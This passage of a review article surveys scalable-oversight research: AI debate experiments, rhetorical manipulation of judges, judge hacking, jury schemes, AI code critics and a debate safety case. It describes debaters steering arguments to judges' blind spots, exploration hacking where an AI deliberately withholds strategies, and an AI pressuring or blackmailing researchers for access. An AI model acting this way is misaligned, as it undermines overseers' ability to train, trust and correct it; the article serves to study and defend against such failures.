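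This is probably because people tend to believe a lone adviser. Rahman and colleagues found that when judges began with the right answer and a consultant argued for the wrong one, only 49.3% still had the right answer at the end. When judges began with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, 74.7% switched to the right answer. A consultant that is right half the time therefore does about as much harm as good. In a debate, a judge who hears a good case for the wrong answer also hears a rebuttal.

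People often have to decide whether to accept one model's answer, which, as Zhang and colleagues pointed out, is essentially a consultancy. But ordinary assistants aren't assigned the wrong answer half the time. In experiments with model judges, Kenton and colleagues also let the AI choose its side. It chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. When it chose wrongly, judges were much better at noticing in debate than in consultancy. When it chose correctly, they did slightly worse in debate, because the opponent sometimes talked them out of a true answer. On questions about a hidden text, consultancy did better overall.

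Whether debate is worth using therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm its errors do. For a restaurant recommendation, it may be better to trust a single assistant that is usually right. If one bad answer could delete a hospital's records, catching that answer would be worth rejecting some good advice.

### Why the margins differ so much

The judges in these experiments evaluated debates without having to argue against an AI themselves. The 21 story judges didn't have to find a decisive quotation in a text they hadn't seen, and the Prolific participants didn't have to defend the history of Concorde against Claude Opus 4.5. The judges were often correct, but their accuracy varied greatly.

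| Experiment | Human judges | Evidence available to the judge | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 21 people selected after weeks of practice | Verified quotations | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 people screened for their views | Sources cited by the AIs | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 92 people who each read one debate | The AIs' own statements | 57.6% |

Verified evidence plausibly explains much of the difference, since a model judge was less accurate without it. But the experiments also differed in how much practice the judges had, what they already knew and how hard the questions were. Nobody has separated these causes by, for example, giving the trained story judges debates without verified quotations. The table therefore doesn't show that human judgement declined as the debaters improved from GPT-4-Turbo to Claude Opus 4.5.

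Cheaper experiments with model judges can't fill this gap, because models seem to gain less from debate, or nothing, when no text is hidden. Kenton and colleagues found that debate had little or no advantage over asking the judge model for its answer. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Many of the models had probably learned most of the answers in training, so a debate gave them little new information and could still mislead them.

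## Rhetoric, speaking order and errors that judges share

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) told debaters to exploit a particular weakness in how people reason and measured how the verdicts changed. The AI debaters in the previous section tried to be persuasive but had no such instruction.

### Detective stories with known culprits

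The researchers, at Brown University, used four short detective stories. In one, a diamond necklace disappears during a party. The thief is Fiona, whose pointed heels left dents in the carpet. One AI accused her, and another accused a colonel whose baggy suit had pockets big enough to hide the necklace. In each story, the researchers had one AI accuse the innocent character whom earlier readers had suspected most.

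Both AIs worked from the full story, while the judge saw only the debate. Each AI described the scene, argued its case and then rebutted the other. The AIs could interpret the evidence freely but could not invent any.

The researchers then had one side's argument and rebuttal rewritten in one of four ways:

- **Anchoring:** the debater kept returning to facts from its opening, so that the judge would see later evidence in their light.
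- **Verbosity:** the debater used far more words than it needed and added one more supporting reason.
- **Jargon:** the debater used legal or forensic vocabulary that added nothing.
- **Fallacies:** the debater relied on a reasoning error, such as pretending that there were only two possibilities.

Each story had one ordinary debate and 16 manipulated ones (four manipulations, two sides, two versions of each), for a total of 68 debates across all the stories. The manipulations helped the true side as often as the false side, so the researchers could separate the effect of rhetoric from the effect of being right.

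They recruited 400 people through Prolific to judge one debate each and excluded 31 who failed a question about the story or read implausibly fast. Judges received $4.50, plus 50 cents if they named the real culprit.

### The 8.6-point shift

When the first speaker used a rhetorical manipulation, 66.9% of judges sided with the first speaker. When the second speaker used one, 49.7% did. Half of that gap, 8.6 percentage points, is the average advantage a manipulation gave the side that used it. The 95% confidence interval is 2.9 to 14.2 points, so the manipulations probably changed some verdicts.

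The results for single manipulations are inconclusive, because only about 75 people judged debates with each one.

| Manipulation | Shift towards the side using it, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |

All four intervals include zero. The differences between the manipulations could also easily be due to chance, so they are not good evidence that long-windedness works better than bad logic.

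Liu and colleagues' figures imply that judges named the real culprit a little over 51% of the time in both the manipulated and the ordinary debates. The manipulations helped both sides equally often, so their effects cancelled out in this average. Judge accuracy alone would therefore have suggested that the rhetoric had no effect.

These judges were also close to guessing, with an accuracy of 51%. People who can hardly tell which side is right may be easier to sway with style than the trained judges who reached 88% on science fiction stories.

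Few judges noticed the manipulation. After giving their verdicts, 55% of those who had read a manipulated debate said they had noticed biased reasoning, but so did 49% of those who had read an ordinary one. Only 30% correctly identified the manipulated side, and 11% identified the type of manipulation.

Judges who identified the manipulated side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for other judges. Liu and colleagues suggest that recognising the bias may lead people to discount the argument. Judges may also have been more willing to call a debater biased after ruling against them. Distrusting a manipulative debater is a mistake when that debater is right, and the judges who identified the manipulated side were no more accurate than the others (52% against 51%).

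### Screened debates and unanswered rhetoric

Six language models judged the manipulated debates before any human saw them. The researchers kept a debate only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed the other way, and they had the rest rewritten until they passed. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of manipulations that had already swayed at least one model, and ordinary jargon or long-windedness would probably have less effect. A trained AI might sway judges more, though, because training would amount to a much longer search, guided by the judge's own verdicts.

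A more serious limitation is that the researchers rewrote only the manipulated side's turns, so the opponent couldn't respond to the changes. If the colonel's accuser switched to forensic jargon, Fiona's accuser still gave a rebuttal written for the plain version and couldn't tell the judge that the jargon was empty. Debate is supposed to work because an opponent points such things out. The experiment measures how easily rhetoric sways people when nobody objects to it, and a live opponent might undo some or all of the effect.

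In the ordinary debates, 70.8% of the 72 judges chose the first speaker. That share was slightly lower, at 66.9%, when the first speaker's case was manipulated, and fell to 49.7% when the second speaker's was. Nearly all of the measured effect therefore came from helping the second speaker. This difference between speakers may be chance, because the ordinary debates had so few judges, but the statistical model assumes that a manipulation works equally well for both.

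Finally, the researchers told the AIs which tricks to use. They didn't test whether an AI trained only to win would discover the same tricks, although Google DeepMind's AI critic, whose critiques kept getting longer, did discover one of them.

### Does it help to speak first?

Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when that debater spoke second. In the ordinary debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. Speaking order seems to have had a much larger effect than any of the manipulations.

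But the speaking order never changed within a story, so either the order or the story could have made the difference. The following figures cover the 242 judges whose written explanations the researchers analysed.

| Story | Who spoke first | Judges who were right |
|---|---|---|
| The missing quarterback | The culprit's accuser | 72% |
| The diamond necklace | The culprit's accuser | 66% |
| The leprechaun's trophy | The innocent suspect's accuser | 51% |
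| The missing briefcase | The innocent suspect's accuser | 29% |

Speaking first may help, or the quarterback and necklace stories may have been easier to judge. Even if order had no effect, there would be a one-in-six chance that the two easiest stories were the two in which the true side went first. Liu and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001, but they calculated it as if each judge were separate evidence about speaking order, when there were only four stories. The 8.6-point shift doesn't have this problem, because each manipulation helped both sides of every story.

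In earlier work, Carro and colleagues found that judges can also favour the second speaker, at least when that speaker reads the first speaker's argument before replying. For their 2026 experiments, they therefore had both AIs write at the same time and produced every debate in both orders. Running the detective-story debates in both orders would have shown whether those judges favoured the first speaker.

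A known bias such as this one is fairly easy to correct, but correcting a bias by teaching judges a rule of thumb is harder. Of the 242 judges, those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest, and Liu and colleagues suggest that directing attention to such evidence might help. In the necklace story, 29 of the 34 judges who cited physical evidence were right, compared with only 4 of the other 16. In the quarterback story, however, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the others. The rule works when the physical evidence points to the culprit, and a debater who knew that judges followed the rule could look for physical evidence that pointed elsewhere.

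### Judge hacking

A judge who makes random errors can still train an honest AI. Suppose a judge gets one debate in ten wrong because of tiredness or a misread sentence. Honest arguments then win 90% of the time. Over thousands of debates, the AI still gets far more reward for honesty than for lying, and the errors only slow its training.

Suppose instead that this judge has a blind spot. On one topic in 100, perhaps anything involving compound probabilities, the judge sides with the liar 80% of the time. At first this hardly matters, because the liar still wins only about 10.7% of debates overall. But a dishonest debater tends to win when it brings up compound probabilities, so training makes it do so more often. If it learns to turn every debate to that topic, it will win 80% of them.

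Judge hacking is when debaters exploit a judge's systematic errors. In a talk at the University of Cambridge, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) argued that debate is open to this because debaters can steer the argument towards the judge's blind spots. Voudouris is a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

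Debaters can steer the judge because they choose the single line of argument the judge follows, and therefore the question the judge answers.

An AI does not have to be cunning to exploit errors that judges share. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* argues that ordinary training on human feedback selects for behavior whose problems people systematically overlook, even when the AI is not very capable.

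Debate has a defence that ordinary feedback lacks, because if Alice heads for a topic on which the judge is unreliable, Bob has a reason to steer away from it. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* reports some support for this from a small image-recognition game, similar to the 2018 digit experiment. When the AIs became more capable and the judge stayed fixed, the judge's accuracy fell in consultancy but held steady in debate.

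However, debate hardly did better than showing the same judge many random parts of the image and combining its answers. The opponent seems to have prevented exploitation of the judge without adding much insight. When the researchers trained the judges too, debate and consultancy were about equally effective. The game had no human judges and no language, so it provides little evidence of how well Bob could steer a person away from a fallacy.

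### Three judges instead of one

Voudouris proposes a partial remedy called debate-by-jury, in which several people judge each debate. The idea goes back to the Condorcet jury theorem, an 18th-century result that a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and their errors are independent.

Suppose three independent judges are each right 70% of the time. The majority-vote formula from the previous section gives

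0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

Now suppose that on one question they share a bias that lowers each judge's chance of being right to 40%. The same calculation gives

0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.064 + 0.288 = 35.2%

Voudouris warns of this effect: when jurors share a bias, combining their votes can amplify the error.

If only one of the three judges has the bias, so that their chances of being right are 70%, 70% and 40%, the majority is right 65.8% of the time. That is worse than a jury without the bias, but far better than the 35.2% for a jury in which all three have it.

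A mixed jury helps only with biases that its members don't share. Most people, for example, greatly underestimate the chance that two people in a room of 23 have the same birthday. Recruiting jurors from several countries and professions would do little to correct that error, unless one of them had studied probability.

Experiments with language models show how much shared errors can matter. *SLMJury* (2026) reports tests of all ten possible three-member juries drawn from five strong model judges. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 points more than the best single judge. The explanation is that the best judges mostly made the same mistakes. If each of *K* judges errs with probability *e*, and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, the variance in the share of judges who err is

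*e*(1 − *e*) × [1 + (*K* − 1)ρ] / *K*

Three judges cut this variance to a third if their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0). When the errors are identical (ρ = 1), the *K* cancels out, and adding judges does not reduce the variance.

Carro and colleagues also tried panels of three to seven copies of the same language model. When they had given most of a panel the same false belief, majority voting preserved the error, and larger panels didn't help. Discussion could make things worse. In seven-member panels, outnumbered judges with a true general belief gave up the right answer 16.5% of the time, while those with a false one adopted the right answer only 8.6% of the time. In more varied panels the pattern reversed, with rates of 11.1% and 27.8%. But the researchers varied both the models and the personalities assigned to them, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped.

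Another idea is to give more weight to confident judges. The Alignment Project, an international research fund, wants researchers to study this. Weighting by confidence slightly improved majority votes among people who had read debates about little-known technologies. It would not have helped with the detective stories, where judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. Judges who said they knew detective stories well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who said they didn't.

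### Assuming that people are sometimes wrong

Irving has described debate as a shortcut through a much larger process, in which people would answer every question that bears on the problem. He points out that even the full process can give the wrong answer if people are systematically biased. Training the debaters better wouldn't fix that.

In 2025 he therefore looked for a debate that would still work if people were wrong on some questions and nobody knew which. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* states the assumption like this:

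P(the human is wrong about *x*) ≤ ε, when *x* is drawn from μ

Here *x* is a question put to the human, μ is a probability distribution over such questions, and ε is a small number such as 0.001.

Alice then argues that a statement is true, and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may replace the human's answers with his own on any set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when her argument would survive errors on any such set of questions.

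Suppose Alice claims that a bridge is safe. If her whole case depends on one human judgement about wind, Bob can overrule that judgement and she loses. If she has five separate lines of evidence, each sufficient alone, he has to overrule something in every one and may use up his allowance of overrules. A fragile argument therefore loses even when its conclusion is true, as in prover-estimator debate.

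Bob can't list every question he would overrule, because there are too many. The proposal is to save a copy of him, called Cliff, before the debate begins. Whenever the debate needs a human answer, Cliff says whether to overrule it, and the system resets him each time so his choices stay consistent. The system also shows Cliff random questions from μ to check that he doesn't overrule too many. Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, which UK AISI concedes could be very hard.

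The choice of questions that μ covers also matters a great deal. If μ covers a million questions of the sort people ordinarily answer, and the human is wrong on 1,000 of them, ε is 0.001. But if trained debaters lead every debate to one of those 1,000 questions, the human will be wrong every time, even though the assumption still holds. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters actually reach, and could define μ by those instead. They would then be assuming that people rarely err on questions chosen by AIs that benefit from human error, which is the assumption that most needs checking.

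A commenter on the post asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answer. The suggested solutions were to give some questions to expert teams with much more time, or to raise ε until the AI system stops making useful progress and then lower it a little. The second method bases ε on how much caution still allows useful progress, which may have little to do with how often people are wrong.

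The other objection is that Bob may be able to overrule every answer that matters to a narrow question. With an ε of 0.001, he can overrule 1,000 answers out of a million. If only 300 of the million questions bear on the bridge, he can overrule all 300, and Alice can't win no matter how safe the bridge is.

### Average accuracy and the worst case

Suppose judges are each right 70% of the time on nine questions in ten, but a shared bias lowers this to 40% on the tenth. On a random sample of questions, bigger juries will be more accurate. They may be less accurate than smaller ones if AIs are trained against these juries and learn to steer every debate to the biased questions.

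| Judges voting | Accuracy on a random sample | Accuracy when debaters always reach a biased question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 74.1% | 35.2% |
| 11 | 85.4% | 24.7% |

A judge who is right 65% of the time on every question would do slightly worse than the single judge in the table on a random sample, but debaters couldn't lower that accuracy by choosing the topic. A majority of three such judges, voting independently, would be right 71.8% of the time on any question the debaters picked.

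In training, an overseer's accuracy on the worst questions that debaters can reach therefore matters more than the overseer's average accuracy. Average accuracy is a better guide when someone uses a debate to make a single decision and the AIs have had no chance to learn that person's weaknesses. The AIs may still have learned weaknesses that most people share.

The experiments with human judges measured the judges' average accuracy. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own work, where debaters argued for fixed statements and could not look for claims that the judges would get wrong. They add that Voudouris, Witte and Akata, in a 2026 paper on judge hacking, consider this worst case crucial. To measure it, researchers would need to let debaters choose their claims and try repeatedly against the same judges, and then report the judges' lowest accuracy as well as their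 average.

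## Oversight methods in which the human must find the flaw

In a debate, the opposing AI has to find the flaw in a false case, and the human judge only has to recognise it. In several other oversight methods, the human has to find the flaw. This requires one of the skills of a good human debater, working out what is wrong with an AI's answer, but the human doesn't have to persuade an audience.

### Amplification and its human questioner

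Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification, an earlier method. In amplification, a human who can't answer a hard question splits it into easier subquestions. An AI answers these, and the human combines the answers. Developers then train the AI to give the combined answer directly, so that it can help with harder questions.

Human time is limited, so developers also train models to imitate the human's part. An Answerer answers questions, a Questioner splits them into subquestions, and a Checker combines the answers to the subquestions.

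The Checker's job resembles that of a debate judge. The Questioner takes the place of the second debater, but it is trained to copy subquestions that people have written, not to win, so it's unlikely to ask a revealing question that wouldn't have occurred to them. Irving and colleagues therefore saw one main difference in what the two methods assume about people: both rely on a human judge to recognise an exposed lie, but standard amplification also relies on a human to think of the questions that expose it.

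The questioner's job in amplification is sometimes easy. Suppose someone wants the best of 4,096 holiday destinations and can compare any two. They can ask for the best one in each half of the list, then split each half in the same way until, after 12 rounds, each list contains a single destination. A debate needs only two statements, because Alice names a destination and Bob wins if he can name a better one. Amplification takes more steps here, but none of them requires insight.

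Finding the right subquestion is much harder when there is no obvious list to split. Suppose an AI says that Ruth can safely start taking simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. Ruth drinks a litre of grapefruit juice a day, which can raise the amount of the drug in her blood to a dangerous level. There might be 5,000 things to ask about Ruth, and only the question about grapefruit matters. Once someone asks it, a layperson can follow the explanation. But a layperson who asks 25 of the 5,000 questions at random has a 0.5% chance of asking that one, while a doctor who can narrow the list to 100 and asks 25 of those has a 25% chance.

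Asking the AI whether anything in Ruth's diet is dangerous may not help, because the same AI already overlooked or hid the grapefruit juice.

Irving and colleagues propose training the Questioner against the Answerer, rewarding the Questioner for questions that help the Checker spot inconsistencies. The Questioner then no longer needs a human to think of the question first. If it asks about grapefruit 90% of the time, and a layperson sees why the answer matters 95% of the time, the layperson will catch the bad advice in about 86% of cases. A layperson who has to choose the questions catches it in less than 0.5% of cases, despite being equally good at recognising the flaw, because no AI is searching for it.

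Letting a model choose the subquestions isn't enough if it has no incentive to expose errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini split questions into subtasks and give people the ones it was unsure about. On the questions the model found hardest, this raised people's accuracy by 25 points for reading comprehension but didn't raise it for detecting deception. The researchers suspect the model's subtasks covered what a conversation was about rather than whether the AI in it was being deceptive. They tested only 191 questions from eight sources, so the figures for each kind of task are rough.

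### Human and model critics of code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) compared people and models as critics of code. They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that points out problems in code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and asked other contractors to review it. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review.

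CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. Contractors who didn't know who wrote each critique preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. For naturally occurring bugs, they preferred the models' critiques 63% of the time, even though a person had already caught these bugs.

McAleese and colleagues gave three reasons for the human reviewers' poor results. The most important was that the reviewers made fewer comments. They also lacked knowledge of particular Python libraries, and some of the bugs were hard to find. The researchers thought some people could surely have beaten the models, so the result applies to OpenAI's usual contractors and not to the best programmers.

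Some contractors received CriticGPT's critique as a draft to edit. They deleted its comments more often than they added their own. The edited critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented bugs. These contractors worked more like judges than critics, because they mostly decided which of the model's objections were valid.

People also recognised flaws that they would probably have missed on their own. CriticGPT criticised some ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated as flawless. When other contractors read the critiques, they agreed in 24% of cases that the answer had a serious problem. Without critiques, a second contractor gave answers rated as flawless a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. Part of this gap may exist because the model picked out the worse answers, but the gap still suggests that the contractors were better at recognising flaws than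 at finding them.

Models have become much better critics since then. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues tested AI code reviewers on 1,000 past changes to open-source software, each of which introduced a bug that people later confirmed. The best reviewer used Claude Opus 5. Its five most important comments included 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before accepting the change, and 64.2% of those that people had discovered only afterwards.

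The test doesn't show whether people or models are better critics overall. Somebody had eventually found every bug in it, and Yang and colleagues didn't measure how many a single person would find in a fixed time. The open-source code may also have been in the models' training data. On a company's private code, AI reviewers' scores fell by up to 25.5 points, partly because more of those bugs required knowledge of the rest of the project.

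*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) covers 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI reviewers, significantly less than the share they adopted from human reviewers. But adoption is a poor measure of whether a reviewer is right, because a developer can reject a correct suggestion or accept a bad one.

OpenAI now has an AI review every proposed change to its code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that programmers change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. OpenAI deliberately let the reviewer miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, since programmers ignore a tool that wastes their time. People have to find the bugs it misses, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that people may stop looking if they treat a clean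 review as a guarantee.

### One person questioning one AI

When a person questions a single AI, no one else is looking for its mistakes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two studies of this situation. They told participants that the AI was usually but not always right, which is closer to ordinary use than consultancy is.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language). Participants made a guess, questioned GPT-3.5 Turbo, and then answered again, spending about seven minutes on each question. The researchers had earlier put the questions to the model directly, and it had answered exactly three of each participant's four correctly.

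Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model's accuracy was 75%, so on average they would have done better to accept its direct answers without asking anything else.

Each participant had one question that the model had originally got wrong, making 192 in total. Participants answered 72 of these correctly. In 20 of the 72, the model gave the right answer this time. In another 40, the participant got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer from its replies. Those 40 are about 21% of the 192, a rough estimate of the flaw-finding rate *f* when ordinary people question an AI. The rate might be lower with a newer model that contradicts itself less.

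Half of the participants had first read arguments that the model had written for both answers. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, and the study found no clear overall benefit. But the participants who had read the arguments did significantly better on the questions that the model had got wrong. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. The result fits the idea that people benefit when the case against an answer comes from something other than their own questioning.

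The second study gave people much more time. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

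The list of suggestions didn't help. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time, and those without it were right 74% of the time. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to be useful to a non-expert. GPT-4 was questioning its own answers, but nobody had trained it to expose its mistakes.

Online research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. The same happened in a later group that earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Someone who confirms three of the AI's minor claims may become more confident in its conclusion, even though the mistake is in a fourth claim they never checked.

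Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation, but online sources may also have been misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need a large group who did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers. They had only ten such people, who averaged 73%. Two of the ten scored 87.5% and 89.6%, higher than any of the 106 who had seen the answers, while two others scored below 60%. Ten people are too few to show that seeing GPT-4's answers lowered the others' scores.

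In an earlier experiment with more encouraging results, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people chatting with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy works well as long as people know things that the model doesn't, but it doesn't require them to find any flaws.

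### Help that hides the flaw

Help from an AI can make people more accurate on average but worse at catching the AI's mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was safe and whether a model was lying. The human verdict on each question was the most common answer from three people. Without AI help, these verdicts were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Claude Sonnet.

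| | Human accuracy when Sonnet was wrong | Human accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| Sonnet's three likeliest answers, with reasons | 20.6% | 61.7% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people did better on the questions Sonnet got right but corrected far fewer of its errors. When Gemini instead split the questions into subtasks for people, their accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, while their overall accuracy rose to 64.5%. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so the help may not account for the whole drop.

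Showing people evidence without a verdict seems to work better. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) reports a study in which people checked facts in 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of people was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest was 89.3% accurate.

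That rose to 91.3% when the people could also see the AI's search results and selected quotations. When they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence as well, they relied on the AI too much. Search results can still leave out the decisive fact, but they don't give people a conclusion. As people became more practised, though, even the evidence stopped helping.

### Another party that can find the flaw

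The human needs a contestant's skill at finding flaws mainly when the protocol supplies no other party that can find them. Ruth's case needs an expert if a human chooses the questions, but a layperson may be enough if an AI has learned to look for mistakes. The freelancers' results suggest that giving the human more time or money is no substitute for skill at finding flaws.

Adding a second AI helps only if it can find the first one's errors. OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write and review code, and Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that it is learning to get around its own checks. They have seen none so far but say they can't measure this directly. Developers act on 46% of the reviewer's comments on code written entirely by the model, compared with 53% for human-written code. This could mean that the reviewer is slightly worse at judging its own kind of code, or that people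 respond differently to comments on code they didn't write.

Even two models from different companies may miss the same flaws. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, Sonnet's errors correlated with Gemini's at 0.60, while human and model errors correlated at 0.41. A judge who always picked the right answer when either member of a pair had it would score 74.9% with Sonnet and Gemini, and 78% to 79% with a human and either model. Even people who are less accurate overall can therefore find flaws that a second AI would miss.

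It is hard to know when to listen to the human. Shi and colleagues tried 260 ways of combining human and model answers, mostly by comparing how confident each was. Even with the best rule for each combination, the results averaged 0.3 points below using whichever of the two was more accurate overall. A person who has found a real flaw may sound no more confident than one who is mistaken, so someone still has to check the objection.

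## A safety case for debate, premise by premise

A judge's success in an experiment is not enough to justify relying on debate. The argument also has to cover how the AIs behave in training and how much harm their remaining mistakes could do once people use them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out such an argument step by step.

Developers write a safety case to show, with reasons and evidence, that a system will be safe where they plan to use it. Buhl and colleagues, mainly at UK AISI, called their safety case for debate a sketch because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet. They concluded that the argument isn't strong with current techniques. But because they list its premises separately, readers can check which human ability each requires.

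### The research agent in the safety case

The AI in the sketch does AI research inside an AI company. One copy answers researchers' questions and can't run code. A second copy runs experiments in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, and it works for perhaps 12 hours on something that would take a person one or two weeks. It then sends back a paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. The main argument is about this second copy.

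In their safety case, Buhl and colleagues have the developers ask the AI only technical questions, not ones that depend on value judgements, because they expect people to be less biased about technical questions. They also assume that the AI is not extremely superhuman.

The setting must be low-stakes, meaning that a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. Suppose one bad decision costs the company at most £500, and the developers retrain the AI after every 200 decisions. The AI can then do at most £100,000 of damage before it is retrained. Controlling a hospital's drug pumps would not be low-stakes, because one wrong command could kill someone.

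### Ten premises and the people they involve

The argument makes four main claims:

1. Training has taught both debaters to play the debate game about as well as they can.
2. When both play that well, the AI is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases, *ε′*.
3. Once the AI is in use, its error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, *ε*.
4. At that error rate, the AI can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

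Each claim has premises of its own. The main ones are:

| Claim | Premise | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debaters can play well with realistic computing power | Debaters |
| 1 | Training has settled down | Training |
| 1 | Neither AI is holding back good arguments | Debaters, during training |
| 2 | Obfuscated arguments don't win | Debaters and the rules |
| 2 | Step-by-step argument leads to the truth | The rules |
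| 2 | People make few systematic errors on the questions they judge | Judge |
| 2 | A model imitates those people accurately | Judge |
| 2 | Small errors don't change the final answer | The arguments |
| 3 | Developers keep training the AI while they use it | Deployment |
| 4 | Serious harm takes more bad actions than the AI can get away with | Deployment |

Two of these premises require good human judgement, either directly or through a model that imitates it, but none requires a human who can beat the AI in an argument.

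Experts also have to think of ways the AI could cause harm, and testers have to look for weaknesses in the debate process. This work requires some of the imagination of a good critic, but it doesn't require anyone to out-argue the AI in front of an audience.

The copy that answers researchers' questions comes closest to being in a contest with humans. Buhl and colleagues say this copy needs a separate argument, which would have to cover the risk that it persuades or blackmails researchers into giving it more access. Researchers would need to resist this pressure, but not necessarily refute the AI's arguments. A company could forbid anyone to grant access on the AI's advice, however good the advice sounded.

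In a forum version of the paper, UK AISI summarised the argument in terms of outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means rewarding what developers actually want, and inner alignment means that the AI keeps pursuing it in new situations. Debate is supposed to provide outer alignment if the AIs don't hold back, obfuscated arguments don't win and the human input is good. Continued training is supposed to provide enough inner alignment when the stakes are low.

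### When a debater holds back

Training can reinforce only the strategies an AI tries. Researchers use the term "exploration hacking" for when an AI deliberately avoids a strategy that would earn a high reward so that training won't reinforce it.

Suppose Alice claims a new training method is safe, and Bob knows of an experiment that shows it isn't. Bob never mentions the experiment in any debate, perhaps because he doesn't want people to learn about that kind of evidence. He therefore never earns a reward for mentioning it, and he doesn't learn to do so in training. His results level off, and the developers may conclude that he is arguing as well as he can.

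Exploration hacking is a debater-side risk because a better judge can't correct it. In the model with *f*, *r* and *g*, Bob's silence lowers the flaw-finding rate *f*. If *f* is 0.1 and *g* is 0.4, even a judge who recognises every flaw Bob states (*r* = 1) is right only 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 46% of the time.

The safety case therefore needs evidence that the AIs aren't passing up large rewards. Buhl and colleagues call such evidence exploration guarantees, and they say nobody yet knows how to get robust ones. One of their ideas is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If Alice's reward doesn't fall much, this is some evidence that she had already found her best strategy. But Bob may be another copy of the same model, and he could hold back during the extra training too. Another idea is to have a trusted model attempt the same task many times, which gives a minimum for what the AI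 should have been able to discover.

This approach doesn't require developers to define or detect scheming. They only have to show that the AI is trying to earn its reward. That helps only if the reward is mostly accurate, because an AI that tries hard to please a bad judge will find more ways to fool it.

### What people have to get right

Debate is meant to shorten a process that Buhl and colleagues call *M*, in which a judge rules on every possible line of dispute. If each claim has ten subclaims and the argument goes down five levels, *M* requires 100,000 final judgements, while a debate requires only one.

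Claim 2 therefore requires debate to give nearly the same answers as *M*, and *M* to be right most of the time. The first requirement depends on the debaters and the protocol, since obfuscated arguments could make debate give a different answer. Buhl and colleagues hope that prover-estimator debate will prevent this.

*M* could be wrong even if the judge never made a mistake. An experienced researcher may rightly sense that a project will fail but be unable to prove it step by step. A false argument can also use one word in two senses. For example, a paper might show that a method is "reliable", meaning it passed its tests, and then argue that "reliable" methods need no supervision. A judge who sees only one of these steps may find nothing wrong with it.

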